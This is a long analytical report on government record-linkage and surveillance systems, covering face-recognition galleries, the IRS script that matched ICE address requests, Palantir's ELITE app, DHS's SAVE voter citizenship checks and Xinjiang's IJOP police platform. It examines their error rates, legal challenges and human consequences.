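The value of better software depends on how many people the gallery covers. The table shows the share of people stopped by officers whom they could identify using a gallery that includes 10% of those people and a larger one that includes 80%. Those two percentages are hypothetical, but the miss rates are measured values for ROC's 2018 and 2023 algorithms.

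| | Gallery covers 10% | Gallery covers 80% |
|---|---|---|
| **2018 algorithm** | 6.9% | 55.2% |
| **2023 algorithm** | 10.0% | 79.8% |

The larger gallery adds 48 percentage points with the old algorithm and 70 with the new one. The new algorithm adds 3 points with the small gallery and 25 with the large one. The larger gallery adds more in both comparisons, even though ROC's improvement was unusually large. If the miss rate instead falls from 4% to 0.2%, as Machine Design reports for 2014 to 2018, the new algorithm adds only 3 points even with the large gallery.

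The small-gallery column comes from firm measurements, because NIST tested both ROC algorithms on 1.6 million faces. The large-gallery column assumes that the same miss rates would hold in a collection the size of the government's. For new software, that assumption is reasonable up to 12 million people, NIST's largest gallery, where Idemia missed only 0.12%. A gallery of 1.2 billion images is about 100 times larger, and the scaling law for identification was typically wrong by 18 points for machine-learning methods when extrapolated that far.

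The figure for the old algorithm with the large gallery, 55.2%, is the least certain and probably much too high. Keeping false alarms at 1% while the gallery grows a hundredfold normally requires a false match rate a hundred times lower. That means setting a higher match threshold, which would make an algorithm that already misses 31% of people miss many more. Agencies needed better algorithms before they could make much use of such large galleries. Now that they have better algorithms, adding people to the gallery improves identification more than another gain in accuracy on good photos.

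An agency still running old software, by contrast, can gain a great deal from an upgrade without collecting new photos. Grother and colleagues suggest that police may find leads in unsolved cases this way. The agency must convert every photo in its gallery again, because new software cannot read the old templates, and it can do this only if it kept the original pictures.

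## Matching taxpayer addresses for immigration enforcement in the United States

A face search helps an officer who can already see the person, but finding someone who could be anywhere in the country requires an address. In 2025, ICE asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, for the addresses of more than a million people. The IRS compared ICE's list with its own files using an ordinary script, and later lawsuits revealed how it worked.

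### Three requests for addresses

ICE asked the IRS for taxpayer information three times, according to a U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia opinion in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025). In February 2025, it requested addresses, Social Security numbers and details of relatives for about 700,000 people with deportation orders. The IRS refused because the request did not meet the legal requirements. In June, ICE asked about its "full alien population", a file of 7,615,279 records according to Bloomberg Government's *ICE Sought Records on 1.3 Million Taxpayers, Filing Shows* (2025). An ICE official said the main goal was to "enrich" ICE's data with the newest addresses. The IRS refused again, and on June 27 ICE sent a shorter list of 1,277,464 records.

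The IRS's acting chief counsel, Andrew De Mello, had told staff not to send anything without his approval. Treasury officials told them to ask a different official, who approved the request the same day. ProPublica reported that De Mello lost his job that day. It also obtained a blueprint for a system that would give ICE addresses on demand. On August 7, the IRS sent ICE 47,289 addresses. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons to Immigration and Customs* (2026) calculated that they belonged to about 46,965 people.

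### What section 6103 requires

Until the 1970s, the president's administration controlled access to tax records. Congress made them confidential in 1976, after the Nixon White House had tried to harass people on its "enemies list". ICE used an exception to this rule, section 6103 of the tax code, that covers non-tax criminal investigations.

Under this exception, the head of an agency or its inspector general must request the information in writing, giving the taxpayer's name and address, the law the agency is enforcing and why the information is relevant. The IRS may then disclose the information only to officers "personally and directly engaged" in that investigation, who may not use it for anything else. Deportation is a civil matter, so ICE cited a law that makes it a crime to stay in the country more than 90 days after a removal order.

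ICE had to supply an address for a person before it could get one from the IRS. Bramwell (2026), in *Judge Says IRS ‘Violated the IRC Approximately 42,695 Times’*, explains that this requirement limits the government to people it has already specifically identified. An agency that has only a name should not be able to search tax files for possible matches.

### How the script matched records

The script first checked that ICE's address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, which it treated as a ZIP code (the American postal code). If ICE had supplied a Social Security number, the script looked for a taxpayer with the same number and name, and returned the last known address without comparing it with ICE's. If ICE had supplied no number, the name and address both had to match exactly. The script did not try matching by name and address when a supplied number was wrong.

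| Outcome | Records | Share of ICE's list |
|---|---|---|
| Matched by name and taxpayer number | 42,695 | 3.3% |
| Matched by name and address | 4,594 | 0.4% |
| Failed the agreement's specifications | about 33,000 | 2.6% |
| No match | about 1.2 million | 93.7% |

The identity number produced 90% of the matches. In the Census Bureau's tests, software found nearly everyone without an identity number, but the names, birth dates and addresses were clean. ICE's file often had the whole address in one field, sometimes without a street or city. The Tax Policy Center's *Linking Tax And ICE Data May Hurt Many US Citizens* also notes that the IRS and ICE files have few fields in common.

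TIGTA found that the script's ZIP code check accepted codes that don't exist, such as 99999, and mistook five-digit house numbers for ZIP codes. It also accepted entries in which ICE had recorded that the person refused to give an address. A judge said ICE could have written "Don't Care 12345" and still received an address, according to Thomson Reuters' *Members of Congress Tell Court IRS Unlawfully Gave ICE Bulk Addresses*. The IRS estimated that ICE's addresses were incomplete or insufficient in less than 5% of the 47,289 cases, or fewer than 2,400.

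These failures broke the agreed rules, but they don't mean that the IRS sent the wrong person's address. A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so a match on it is worth about 30 bits on the Fellegi–Sunter scale. A match on a typical surname adds about 10 bits. The total of about 40 bits is well above the 34.9 needed for 99% precision in a population the size of the United States.

That calculation assumes that ICE's file had the right number for each person. If a clerk mistyped a number, or someone had used a relative's, the match could lead to another taxpayer. TaxProf Blog (2026) warns that ICE might then try to deport the wrong person. FedScoop's *IRS broke the law more than 40K times by sharing addresses* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts cited a "high potential for misidentification". TIGTA could not trace ICE's records to their source, so its evaluation doesn't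 establish how often this happened.

### Why most of the list produced no address

ICE received no address for more than 96% of the records on its list. The agreement's specifications explain little of this. One of them required a record to be at least 90 days old, apparently because of the 90-day limit in the criminal law. If every record that failed the specifications had instead produced a match, ICE would have received addresses for 6.3% of the list rather than 3.7%. If those records had matched at the same rate as the others, ICE would have received only about 1,300 more addresses.

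The script ignored the address in ICE's file whenever it had a taxpayer number, so old addresses there could have prevented matches only for people without a number. Old addresses in the IRS's files would have made the results less useful, because an officer might visit a home the person left years ago, but they would not have prevented matches by number.

The other two explanations are that many people on the list were absent from the tax files, and that the script failed to match people who were in them. TIGTA found clear examples of the second problem. The script treated "AVENUE", "AVE" and "AVE." as different. It could not match John Michael Doe to Johnmichael Doe, even when both records had the same taxpayer number. It also matched by number only if the tax account had recent activity, so someone who had stopped filing might look absent.

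TIGTA looked for examples of missed matches but did not count them, so it is unclear whether ICE was limited more by the tax records available or by the matching software. The yield of 3.7% is consistent with either. If 4% of the people on ICE's list had a usable tax record, the script found 93% of those people, and perfect software would have helped ICE very little, adding about 3,800 addresses. If 40% had one, the script found only 9% of them, and perfect software would have added about 464,000 addresses, multiplying the total by more than ten.

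The IRS could narrow this range without new data by having clerks search by hand for a random sample of 1,000 unmatched people, or by rerunning the script after standardizing the names and addresses. Simple cleaning rules, such as changing every "AVENUE" to "AVE", would fix most of the errors that TIGTA describes. A language model would be more useful for messier entries, where names are in the wrong order or a street appears in the middle of a sentence.

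A more flexible matcher could also do harm by returning wrong addresses if most people on the list are absent from the tax files. At the error rates in Dasanaike's test with missing voters, for 1.2 million absent people, fastLink would return about 22,000 wrong addresses and EnsembleLink about 78,000, which is more than all the addresses the IRS sent. An exact match on a taxpayer number avoids most of these errors, so the risk is greatest for people whose number ICE doesn't have.

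The Tax Policy Center argues that AI matching would also need training, testing and experts to review possible matches, and that staff cuts have left the IRS with few people for this work. The argument about training is now weaker because EnsembleLink needs none, but experts would still have to review possible matches.

### What the courts decided

The courts have treated the agreement between the agencies differently from how the IRS carried it out. On February 24, 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refused to block the agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), the court found the text of section 6103 "crystal clear". The exception withholds information that comes from taxpayers themselves, but it specifically does not count identity details, including addresses,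 as such information. The immigrant groups that sued had argued that Congress never meant the exception for mass requests for addresses alone, but the court found no such limit in the law. It ruled only on the agreement as written, and stressed that each request still had to meet strict conditions.

Two days later, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly of the federal trial court in Washington found that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", once for each address it disclosed after matching a name and number. She had already stopped the sharing in November 2025. In each case, the IRS had failed to make the required check that ICE's request contained the taxpayer's address. Many of the disclosed addresses may well have belonged to the people ICE wanted.

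A programmer could easily add the missing check, but doing so would remove much of the benefit to ICE. If the script compared ICE's address only with the latest one on file, every match would confirm an address ICE already had. ICE would learn a new address only if the IRS also checked older ones, found a match and then sent the newest. The legal condition therefore limits the search to people ICE could once have located.

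On September 8, 2026, a different panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld Kollar-Kotelly's order, both because of the missing address and because ICE had named a single employee as "personally and directly engaged" in more than a million investigations. The government had argued that an officer can be directly engaged in an investigation that begins with a broad look at agency data. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) quotes Judge Cornelia Pillard's objection that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review". She called the government's complaint that the order hindered law enforcement "a gripe with Congress, not the court".

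The two appeals decisions are compatible. The IRS may give ICE addresses for criminal investigations, but ICE must supply an address for each person and name officers who are actually working on the case. These requirements limit the scale more than the software does. The IRS normally answers about 30,000 requests a year under these rules, and the June list would take about 43 years at that pace.

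A separate order from the Massachusetts court, issued on February 5, 2026, bars ICE and its parent department from using the addresses they already have. The government appealed, and the First Circuit heard the case on October 7. Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* says the judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the exception could expose almost anyone's tax returns.

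A simple script and a new source of data produced 47,289 addresses in six weeks. Court orders have kept officers from acting on them, and ICE has told the courts that it keeps the addresses on one government computer and has not used them to deport anyone.

In June 2026 ICE also agreed to buy taxpayer identification numbers from a private provider, according to TaxProf Blog's *TIGTA* (2026). The stated purpose is to help with fraud investigations, but critics call such contracts a way around the court orders. Section 6103 restricts what the IRS may disclose, but it generally doesn't cover a company that gets the same number from a bank or a landlord. Having more numbers would also make any future match with a government file much easier, since nine tenths of the matches in 2025 came from using them.

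### ELITE, Palantir's app for finding people

The tax match used one outside source and returned one address per person, but ICE officers also have an app that combines many sources. Loftus (2026), in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, reports that the app, Palantir's ELITE, appeared on deportation officers' phones during the winter operation in Minneapolis, where ICE also used Mobile Fortify. ELITE uses data from government agencies and other sources to produce dossiers on people, lists of targets and maps of their locations. It also gives a "confidence score" for how accurate the information on a target is. 404 Media has reported that some of the addresses come from the federal health department, which oversees Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes.

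Health-program addresses, like tax addresses, would be valuable because they may be newer than those in an old immigration file. People have to tell a benefits office where they live to receive its letters.

Once an agency has joined its sources, ordinary database software can compile the dossiers and map the addresses. AI is more likely to matter in scoring the addresses. Suppose the joined records give three addresses for one man, from a 2019 visa form, a 2024 car registration and a two-month-old benefits record. A rule that picks the newest address needs no AI. A trained model might do better by learning which sources go out of date fastest, or by detecting that two records took their address from the same old form. The AI's contribution would be how many more people officers find by using the model's choice instead of the newest address, with the same joined data.

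The public lacks the information to make that comparison. Loftus reports that the government never published the legally required privacy assessment for ELITE, which would normally explain what data the system uses and where it comes from. Even publishing the scoring formula would not be enough, because a score of 90 is informative only if about 90 of every 100 addresses with that score are correct. ICE could check this by recording what officers find at each address they visit.

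The score's accuracy also matters to people who are not on any list. If officers visit 1,000 addresses and 80% are current, they go to the wrong home 200 times, compared with 50 times if 95% are current. A reliable score could therefore protect other residents as well as help ICE. Officers who trust an unreliable score could be falsely confident about whose home they are at.

Neither Palantir nor the Department of Homeland Security responded to Loftus's requests for comment on the app. The department has defended the data sharing behind such systems. In *Courts Split on Role IRS Can Play in Immigration Enforcement, Data Sharing* (Lucas, 2026), its spokeswoman Tricia McLaughlin calls sharing across agencies essential to "identify who is in our country", including violent criminals, and to find security threats and people who wrongly receive public benefits. This argument for combining data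 would apply equally to an app without AI.

As with Mobile Fortify, arrest totals could not show how much ELITE adds, because ICE began using the app while it was hiring more than 12,000 employees. Five ICE officials told Loftus that every deportation officer gets the app on a work phone, and one recently hired officer said people can use it before their background checks are complete.

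## Checking voters' citizenship with the SAVE system

States use SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) system, to search their voter rolls for people who are not US citizens and so cannot vote in federal elections. Its accuracy is easier to judge than ELITE's because local election officials have checked many of its results by hand, while the public cannot check how often ELITE's addresses are right.

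### From checking benefits to checking voters

SAVE stands for Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements. DHS created it under an immigration law meant to keep government benefits from going to noncitizens, and more than 1,300 agencies use it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Until 2025 it was of little use for checking voter rolls because election officials needed each voter's immigration number, which registration forms don't ask for, and had to pay for searches and run them one at a time.

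In March 2025, President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to federal citizenship data. According to an investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune (2026), the main addition to SAVE was Social Security data, which covers millions of Americans who had never appeared in immigration files. States could now search by full or partial Social Security number and upload a whole voter roll at once. An official at US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the DHS branch that runs SAVE, said his team tested and released the new version in two weeks. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) reports that the agency later linked SAVE to passport records.

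SAVE first looks up a voter's citizenship in the Social Security data. If those data list the person as a noncitizen, DHS searches other databases for newer information. The new capability came from a shared number, bulk uploads and permission to combine the databases, and it required no advance in AI.

States ran more than 60 million voter queries through SAVE in roughly the first year, according to The Washington Times (2026). By March 2026, DHS had used SAVE to help flag more than 25,000 possible noncitizens and more than 330,000 dead people on voter rolls. DHS referred over 20,000 names to its criminal investigators.

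### Texas: 2,724 flags among 18 million voters

Texas was one of the first states to check its entire roll. In October 2025, the Texas Secretary of State announced in *Texas Completes Citizenship Verifications in the SAVE Database* (2025) that SAVE had flagged 2,724 of more than 18 million registered voters. The office sent the names to the counties to investigate. Eleven months later, the state had confirmed that 578 of the flagged voters were citizens and had referred 117 cases of possible noncitizen voting to the attorney general, according to Contreras (2026) in *Texas officials announce charges, investigations related to noncitizen voting*.

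SAVE therefore wrongly flagged at least 0.003% of the roll, or about one voter in 31,000, but those 578 people make up 21% of the flags. The percentages differ because the first is a share of everyone on the roll, nearly all of whom are citizens, and the second is a share of the few people SAVE flagged.

The gap between the two figures depends on how common noncitizens are on the voter roll. The table assumes that the other 2,146 flagged people are all noncitizens, which would be about one in 8,400 voters. It shows what would happen if noncitizens were more or less common while SAVE made the same 578 mistakes and found the same share of noncitizens.

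| Noncitizens on the roll | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many | 21,460 | 578 | 3% |
| As supposed for Texas | 2,146 | 578 | 21% |
| A tenth as many | 215 | 578 | 73% |

SAVE's mistakes mostly affect citizens born abroad, especially naturalized citizens, so these groups face a higher risk than the overall rate of one in 31,000. If one million Texas voters were naturalized and all 578 wrongly flagged voters were among them, the rate in that group would be about one in 1,700.

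Texas has publicly accounted for 695 of the flagged voters, which leaves 2,029. Not all of these cases are still open. The state refers only noncitizens who voted, so the 2,029 may include noncitizens who registered but never voted. Declare's *Texas, Arizona Officials Release New Findings about Noncitizen Voters* (2026) says it will lower its count for Texas from 2,724 to 117, but the 117 are suspected of voting as noncitizens, while the 2,724 are possible noncitizen registrations. The 2,029 may also include citizens who never answered a letter. Under Texas law, a county cancels a flagged voter's registration if the voter doesn't reply within 30 days, so a cancellation is not evidence that someone is a noncitizen. SAVE's precision in Texas could be anywhere from 4%, if only the 117 are noncitizens, to 79%, if everyone not yet cleared is a noncitizen.

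### Results in other places

The measured error rate also depends on how thoroughly officials check the flags. In early 2026, ProPublica and The Texas Tribune collected data from 97 Texas counties that had tried to verify their lists of flagged voters. A little over 5% of those voters had turned out to be citizens. By September, the statewide figure for the same flags was 21%.

The table compares Texas with places where officials checked smaller lists. The Missouri figures come from a second federal search, while those for Denton County, Texas, and Maricopa County, Arizona, come from local investigations.

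| Place | Flagged voters checked | Found to be citizens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, statewide | 2,724 | 578 | 21% |
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | 12 | 14% |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | 41 | 55% |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 | 81% |
| Maricopa County, Arizona | 60 | 52 | 87% |

Denton County's 14% is a minimum, because its staff got clear answers for only 26 of the 84 voters. Of those 26, 12 (46%) were citizens. Maricopa County's 87% is probably too high for its whole list. SAVE flagged 137 people there, and the county attorney investigated only the 60 with voting records. Citizens are more likely to vote than noncitizens who registered by mistake, so those 60 probably included a larger share of citizens than the full list did.

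Missouri's rates are harder to dismiss. The state looked up about 6,000 voters whom it already had reason to suspect, rather than its whole roll. Narrowing the pool this way probably lowered precision, although it raised precision in the first section's example. Voters whom officials suspect of being noncitizens are likely to include many naturalized citizens, whose records are the most likely to be out of date.

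The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published the first systematic study of SAVE in December 2026. SAVE flagged 0.018% of the voters it checked (Stella, 2026, *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens*). The study's 22% error rate comes from four jurisdictions for which the researchers had detailed data (Nissenbaum, 2026, *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*). The center says the true rate is "likely higher," which is plausible because a citizen who ignores a letter looks the same in the data as a noncitizen who does. But the four jurisdictions are not a random sample of the country, so the national rate could be higher or lower.

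### Which errors need more data and which need better matching

Most known errors come from outdated information. Immigrants often get a Social Security number years before they become citizens, and the Social Security Administration may not learn of the change. The Texas Tribune reports that several audits found the agency's citizenship data outdated or incomplete, especially for naturalized citizens. The agency confirmed in a letter that the data are not reliable for checking citizenship, according to Fair Elections Center's *Voting Rights Project*.

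A better matching model cannot correct an outdated citizenship status. If a woman naturalized in 2019 and never told the Social Security Administration, her record there may look exactly like that of a woman who is still a noncitizen. Software could link both records to the right voters and still flag both women. A model might estimate from their ages and years in the country which of them had probably naturalized, but an election office can't cancel or keep a registration based on a guess.

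Adding another database can correct cases where SAVE wrongly labels a voter a noncitizen. Missouri's election integrity director asked USCIS why SAVE had called a voter a noncitizen in October 2025 and a citizen a few weeks later. An official replied that DHS had gained access to passport data between the two searches. In January 2026, Missouri sent counties revised lists, and St. Louis County's fell from 691 names to 133. This is close to an experiment on the effect of adding a database, since the same voters were searched before and after the government added one. The comparison is imperfect because USCIS was also refining how it retrieved and reviewed its data, and Missouri didn't say what had caused the changes to the lists.

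Some of the errors, however, came from weak record linkage. DHS's own files contain some of the most accurate citizenship information, but SAVE could search them only with a person's DHS number, which it could not always find. The government already had the correct records and was allowed to use them, so software that found the DHS number from a name, birth date and Social Security number could have cleared some of these voters. The Census Bureau's results suggest that this is feasible when those details are accurate. It is harder for people whose names changed when they married or naturalized.

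SAVE can also make wrong links, taking one person's status from another person's record. *The ‘SAVE’ Tool Could Disenfranchise U.S. Citizens* (Swift and Huang, 2025), an early critique for the group Protect Democracy, lists matching across datasets as one of SAVE's inherent challenges. State results don't separate errors caused by wrong links from those caused by outdated records. Wrong links are probably rarer, because the last four digits of a Social Security number, worth about 13 bits on the linkage scale, are usually enough to identify the right person when combined with a full name and birth date.

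The hardest cases are citizens with no citizenship record for SAVE to find. USCIS told Congress that the most common errors in its manual checks involve people who were citizens at birth but were born abroad and never got an official record of it, and children who became citizens automatically through a parent. The government may still list such a child as a green card holder decades later. If the person has a passport, that would solve the problem. Otherwise, software might link the child to the parent's naturalization record and infer that the child became a citizen too, much as the Census Bureau uses relatives' addresses to find people. That would require good matching and records that connect children to their parents.

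Some mistakes had nothing to do with citizenship data. DHS said in July 2026 that it had found about 2,500 noncitizen voters in Georgia. Groves (2026) reports in *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* that most of them had applied to register but were still "pending" and had never been on the roll. A programmer could have removed them by filtering on one field.

### How joining records both creates and corrects errors

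Once DHS linked Social Security files to the voter rolls, an outdated entry that had previously done a voter little harm could cause them to lose their registration. Combining the databases created a new kind of mistake from old data, without anyone changing a record.

But officials also corrected many of these mistakes by joining more records. The Texas Department of Public Safety (DPS), which issues driver's licenses, requires proof of citizenship from people who register to vote there and keeps copies. The state did not check those files before it sent the 2,724 names to counties. In Collin County, 59 of 109 flagged voters had registered through DPS, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). In Travis County, officials learned in December 2025 that 11 of their 97 flagged voters had proved their citizenship to DPS, though a county filing quoted by The Washington Times puts the number at 65.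 Texas eventually compared the whole list with DPS records, and in July 2026 it told counties to reinstate anyone those records cleared (Contreras, 2026, *Texas finds some registered voters wrongly flagged as noncitizens*).

In 2024, before the overhaul, Iowa's first counts of noncitizen voters came from incomplete state data and fell sharply when officials compared them with federal immigration records, according to Votebeat (2025). The final total was 277 registered noncitizens, 35 of whom had voted, among nearly 2.3 million voters.

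State files can be wrong too. In an April 2026 letter to USCIS, Jane Nelson, then the Texas secretary of state, said that some driver's license records did not show a person's current citizenship. The letter was obtained through a records request and described by The Texas Tribune. In 2019, Texas had to abandon a search based on state data after the search misidentified thousands of citizens, many of them naturalized.

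License files can mislead in one search and help in another because old records of citizenship are more reliable than old records of noncitizenship. People rarely lose US citizenship, so a ten-year-old copy of a passport is still good evidence. A ten-year-old record that someone is a noncitizen is much weaker evidence because the person may have naturalized since then. A sensible rule would therefore clear a voter if any reliable source shows citizenship and would never treat an old noncitizen record as final. This rule needs no AI, and each added database can only reduce the number of citizens flagged.

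It could also make SAVE miss more noncitizens, because a noncitizen wrongly linked to a citizen's record would pass the check. The state investigations can't detect these misses, since they cover only people SAVE flagged. SAVE's recall is therefore much less certain than its precision. DHS could measure recall by running SAVE on a sample of known noncitizens.

In Denton County, 14 of the 26 flagged voters whose status became clear were noncitizens. All 14 had said so on their registration forms, but election workers registered them anyway. Software that checked the forms for that answer could have found all 14 without any federal data.

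### A first screen or a final answer

SAVE's defenders say critics hold it to the wrong standard. When Texas first used it to refer 33 voters in June 2025, the state called it perhaps the "most current and accurate data set there is" on citizenship, according to the Washington Examiner's *Texas Secretary of State refers 33 potential noncitizens for voter fraud*. The same search confirmed that dozens of other voters had naturalized. Nelson still called SAVE "critically important" in the letter that questioned its accuracy. The state's elections director, Christina Adkins, said in July 2026 that most of SAVE's data agreed with DPS records. That agreement is some evidence that SAVE links voters to the right records, but weaker evidence that the records are current, because two agencies can hold the same outdated status for a person.

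Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division responsible for SAVE, says the system gives states a tool and leaves the decision to them. The Bipartisan Policy Center largely agrees that it can work this way, finding that SAVE performs poorly as the only check on citizenship but is valuable as a first screen. Checking the Texas roll by hand would take 300,000 hours at one minute per voter, compared with about 2,700 hours if SAVE does the first pass and staff spend an hour on each flagged voter.

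The argument depends on officials doing the second check. Missouri told counties to temporarily bar flagged voters before it had confirmed their status. The city of St. Louis declined on its lawyer's advice, and about 70 county clerks from both parties signed a letter saying there were better ways to keep noncitizens off the rolls. Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, said no system is completely accurate. He called it a "good point" when asked whether barring voters before verifying the results was a problem.

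A flag can also lead to a criminal investigation. DHS investigators were sent 20,000 names. If 22% of them belonged to citizens, as in the four jurisdictions, about 4,400 citizens were referred. *Inside Trump's Failed Hunt For Noncitizen Voters* (Fifield, 2026) reports that agents in Minnesota subpoenaed records on about 130 people and referred one for prosecution. Some of the others may have been flagged correctly, because a noncitizen who registered by accident and never voted may have committed no crime worth charging. But the result suggests that investigators gained little from having more leads than they could properly examine.

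Another defense of SAVE is its official accuracy rate, which was 98% in 2025. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project told The Washington Times that she was "pretty happy with that for a government program". The rate covers only manual checks by USCIS staff, who review cases in which SAVE's records conflict with a person's claim to be a citizen. It was 99% in 2024, and the agency has lowered its target from 99% to 97%. Even at 98% accuracy, many flags can be wrong. If 7% of the people under review were noncitizens and staff were right about 98% of both groups, about 21% of those they judged to be noncitizens would be citizens. Jenks wants the government to improve SAVE by linking it to IRS data and getting more states to share their records.

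### The Supreme Court's order

In June 2026, a federal judge in Washington blocked the overhaul, ruling that it violated the Privacy Act and other laws. DHS paused some of SAVE's features. In July, a different judge ordered DHS to restore access for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio under an earlier settlement.

On September 25, the Supreme Court put the June ruling on hold while the government appeals. Votebeat's *Supreme Court rules in favor of Trump’s SAVE system* (2026) explains that the order was unlikely to affect the November elections, because federal law bars states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of a federal election. Officials could still check individual voters, and after the election the government could resume searching whole rolls. The order doesn't decide whether the overhaul was legal, and the June ruling could take effect again if the government loses its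 appeal.

If it does, better software could restore little of what states would lose. Without Social Security data, an election office would again need immigration numbers that it doesn't have for most voters, and SAVE would again cover few people born in the United States.

The Bipartisan Policy Center recommends that Congress create a citizenship check instead. It suggests expanding Help America Vote Verification, a system that the Social Security Administration set up in 2004 to verify new voters' Social Security numbers, and says this could be more accurate than SAVE. The expanded system would be more accurate only if Congress also arranged for the Social Security Administration to receive prompt notice of each naturalization, since many of SAVE's errors came from that agency's outdated records.

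## Xinjiang's police platform: joined records, simple rules and many officers

Unlike SAVE, which checks one fact about each voter, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) combines records of many parts of daily life. Police in Xinjiang, a region of northwestern China, use it to flag people and send officers to investigate them. The platform collects data on everyone in Xinjiang, but the region's 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims have faced the heaviest consequences. According to estimates that Human Rights Watch considers credible, up to a million of them were in "political education" camps at one point. The Chinese government has never explained how the platform works, so outsiders know about it mainly from a copy of the police app and several leaked files.

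### The data and the rules

Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* examines a version of the app from November 2017. A security company took the app apart and read its code, but had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers. The analysis shows the checks the platform assigned to officers, but the central system that flagged people remains "largely a black box".

The platform attaches records to each person's national ID number from checkpoints, street cameras, devices that detect nearby phones, car registrations, gas stations, electricity meters, package deliveries and officials' visits to homes. Linking these records is fairly easy because the government makes people identify themselves so often that police can usually match one number to another. Since July 2016, for example, drivers in Xinjiang have had to swipe an ID card before buying gasoline.

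The table lists some of the app's checks. The last column is an estimate of the simplest software that could do each job, and the real platform may use more complex software.

| What triggers a check | Records needed | Simplest software |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the owner buys gasoline for a car | Gas station ID swipes, license plates, car registrations | Plate reader and a comparison of two ID numbers |
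| A phone goes "off-grid" | Phone location records | Time since the last signal |
| A relative has been abroad for more than 30 days | Border and family records | Subtraction of two dates |
| A household uses an "unusual" amount of electricity | Meter readings | A fixed limit, or a comparison with past use |
| A person on a watch list reaches a checkpoint | Watch list, ID cards, phone identifiers, photos | Exact match, or face recognition |

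Human Rights Watch concludes that much of the platform seems to run on "simple conditional statements" and may be less sophisticated than the authorities advertise. James Mulvenon, an American specialist in Chinese government documents, disagrees. He told ICIJ, an international consortium of investigative journalists, that the platform uses machine learning and replaces human judgment with AI. Studying the app can't settle the dispute, because a learned model on the central server could send officers the same alerts as a fixed rule. The leaked files are more useful because they describe some of the searches and their results.

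### Four bulletins from June 2017

ICIJ published the files in 2019 as part of the China Cables leak. They include four bulletins in which Xinjiang's Communist Party security command told local officials what the platform had found. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017) gives the clearest example of data fusion. The command compared 1,869,310 Uyghur users of Kuai Ya, a file-sharing app also known as Zapya, with lists of fugitives, unauthorized imams, people who had stayed abroad and other groups. This left 40,557 people for officers to investigate one by one. The largest group, 26,602 people, were criminal detainees or people connected to them (the English translation is unclear).

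Software can do this by matching ID numbers on two lists, and the match made the investigation practical. Local officials had three days to report back. If each check took two hours and officers worked ten hours a day, investigating every Kuai Ya user would have required about 125,000 officers, compared with about 2,700 for the shorter list.

Two other bulletins describe similar searches. Bulletin No. 9 (2017) reports 4,122 people who had used the same ID card to open and close an account at least three times. A program can find such people by counting. Bulletin No. 2 (2017) lists 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had become citizens of other countries and applied for Chinese visas. But No. 9 also says "the adjustment of identification models" helped reduce communication with people abroad. It doesn't explain what those models were, so the command may have used statistical methods as well as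 counting and matching.

Bulletin No. 14 (2017) reports that the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons" in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang in the week of June 19 to 25. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's term for the camps, and put 706 in criminal detention. They placed 2,096 under surveillance and reported that they could not detain 5,508 for the time being. The results varied greatly between prefectures.

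| Prefecture | People flagged | Sent to camps or criminal detention | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotan | 3,282 | 3,017 | 92% |
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 | 68% |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,385 | 58% |
| Kezhou | 2,596 | 822 | 32% |

The bulletin's four outcomes add up to 419 fewer people than its stated total, and its prefecture figures add up to 200 more, but these errors are too small to explain the gap of 60 percentage points between Hotan and Kezhou. Officials in Hotan may have been harsher, or more of the people flagged in Kezhou may have moved away. Either way, flags from the same platform in the same week led to very different results in the two prefectures.

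The bulletin also describes problems linking records that compulsory ID checks had not solved. Some people had moved, some used phones registered to others, and some used dead people's documents. The command ordered police, village work teams and groups of neighbors to visit homes and question people until they had resolved each case.

The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news". Its embassy in London said that the centers provide vocational training to prevent terrorism, that trainees' personal freedom is guaranteed, and that Xinjiang had gone three years without a terrorist incident. Mulvenon judged the documents authentic because they follow the format of classified Chinese files exactly. The Intercept (2021) later obtained a separate police database from Ürümqi, the regional capital, that confirmed many elements of the repression. The claim of three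 years without an incident is hard to check because the government controls information about violence in Xinjiang. Even if it is true, it is little evidence of the platform's effect, since the authorities also built thousands of police stations, confiscated passports and detained a large part of the population.

### Why people were detained

Two leaked lists record officials' reasons for detaining particular people. The Aksu List, which Human Rights Watch (2020) analyzed, names more than 2,000 people whom the platform had flagged and officials had sent to camps by late 2018. One woman was detained for "links to sensitive countries". Her entry lists four calls she received from a foreign number in March 2017 and gives their length in seconds. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached her sister.

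Officials cited terrorism or extremism for about 10% of the people on the Aksu List, but accused none of them of committing or planning violence. About four fifths of that group were on the list because of a relative. The list leaves out people whom officers investigated and let go, so it can't show what share of the platform's flags led to detention.

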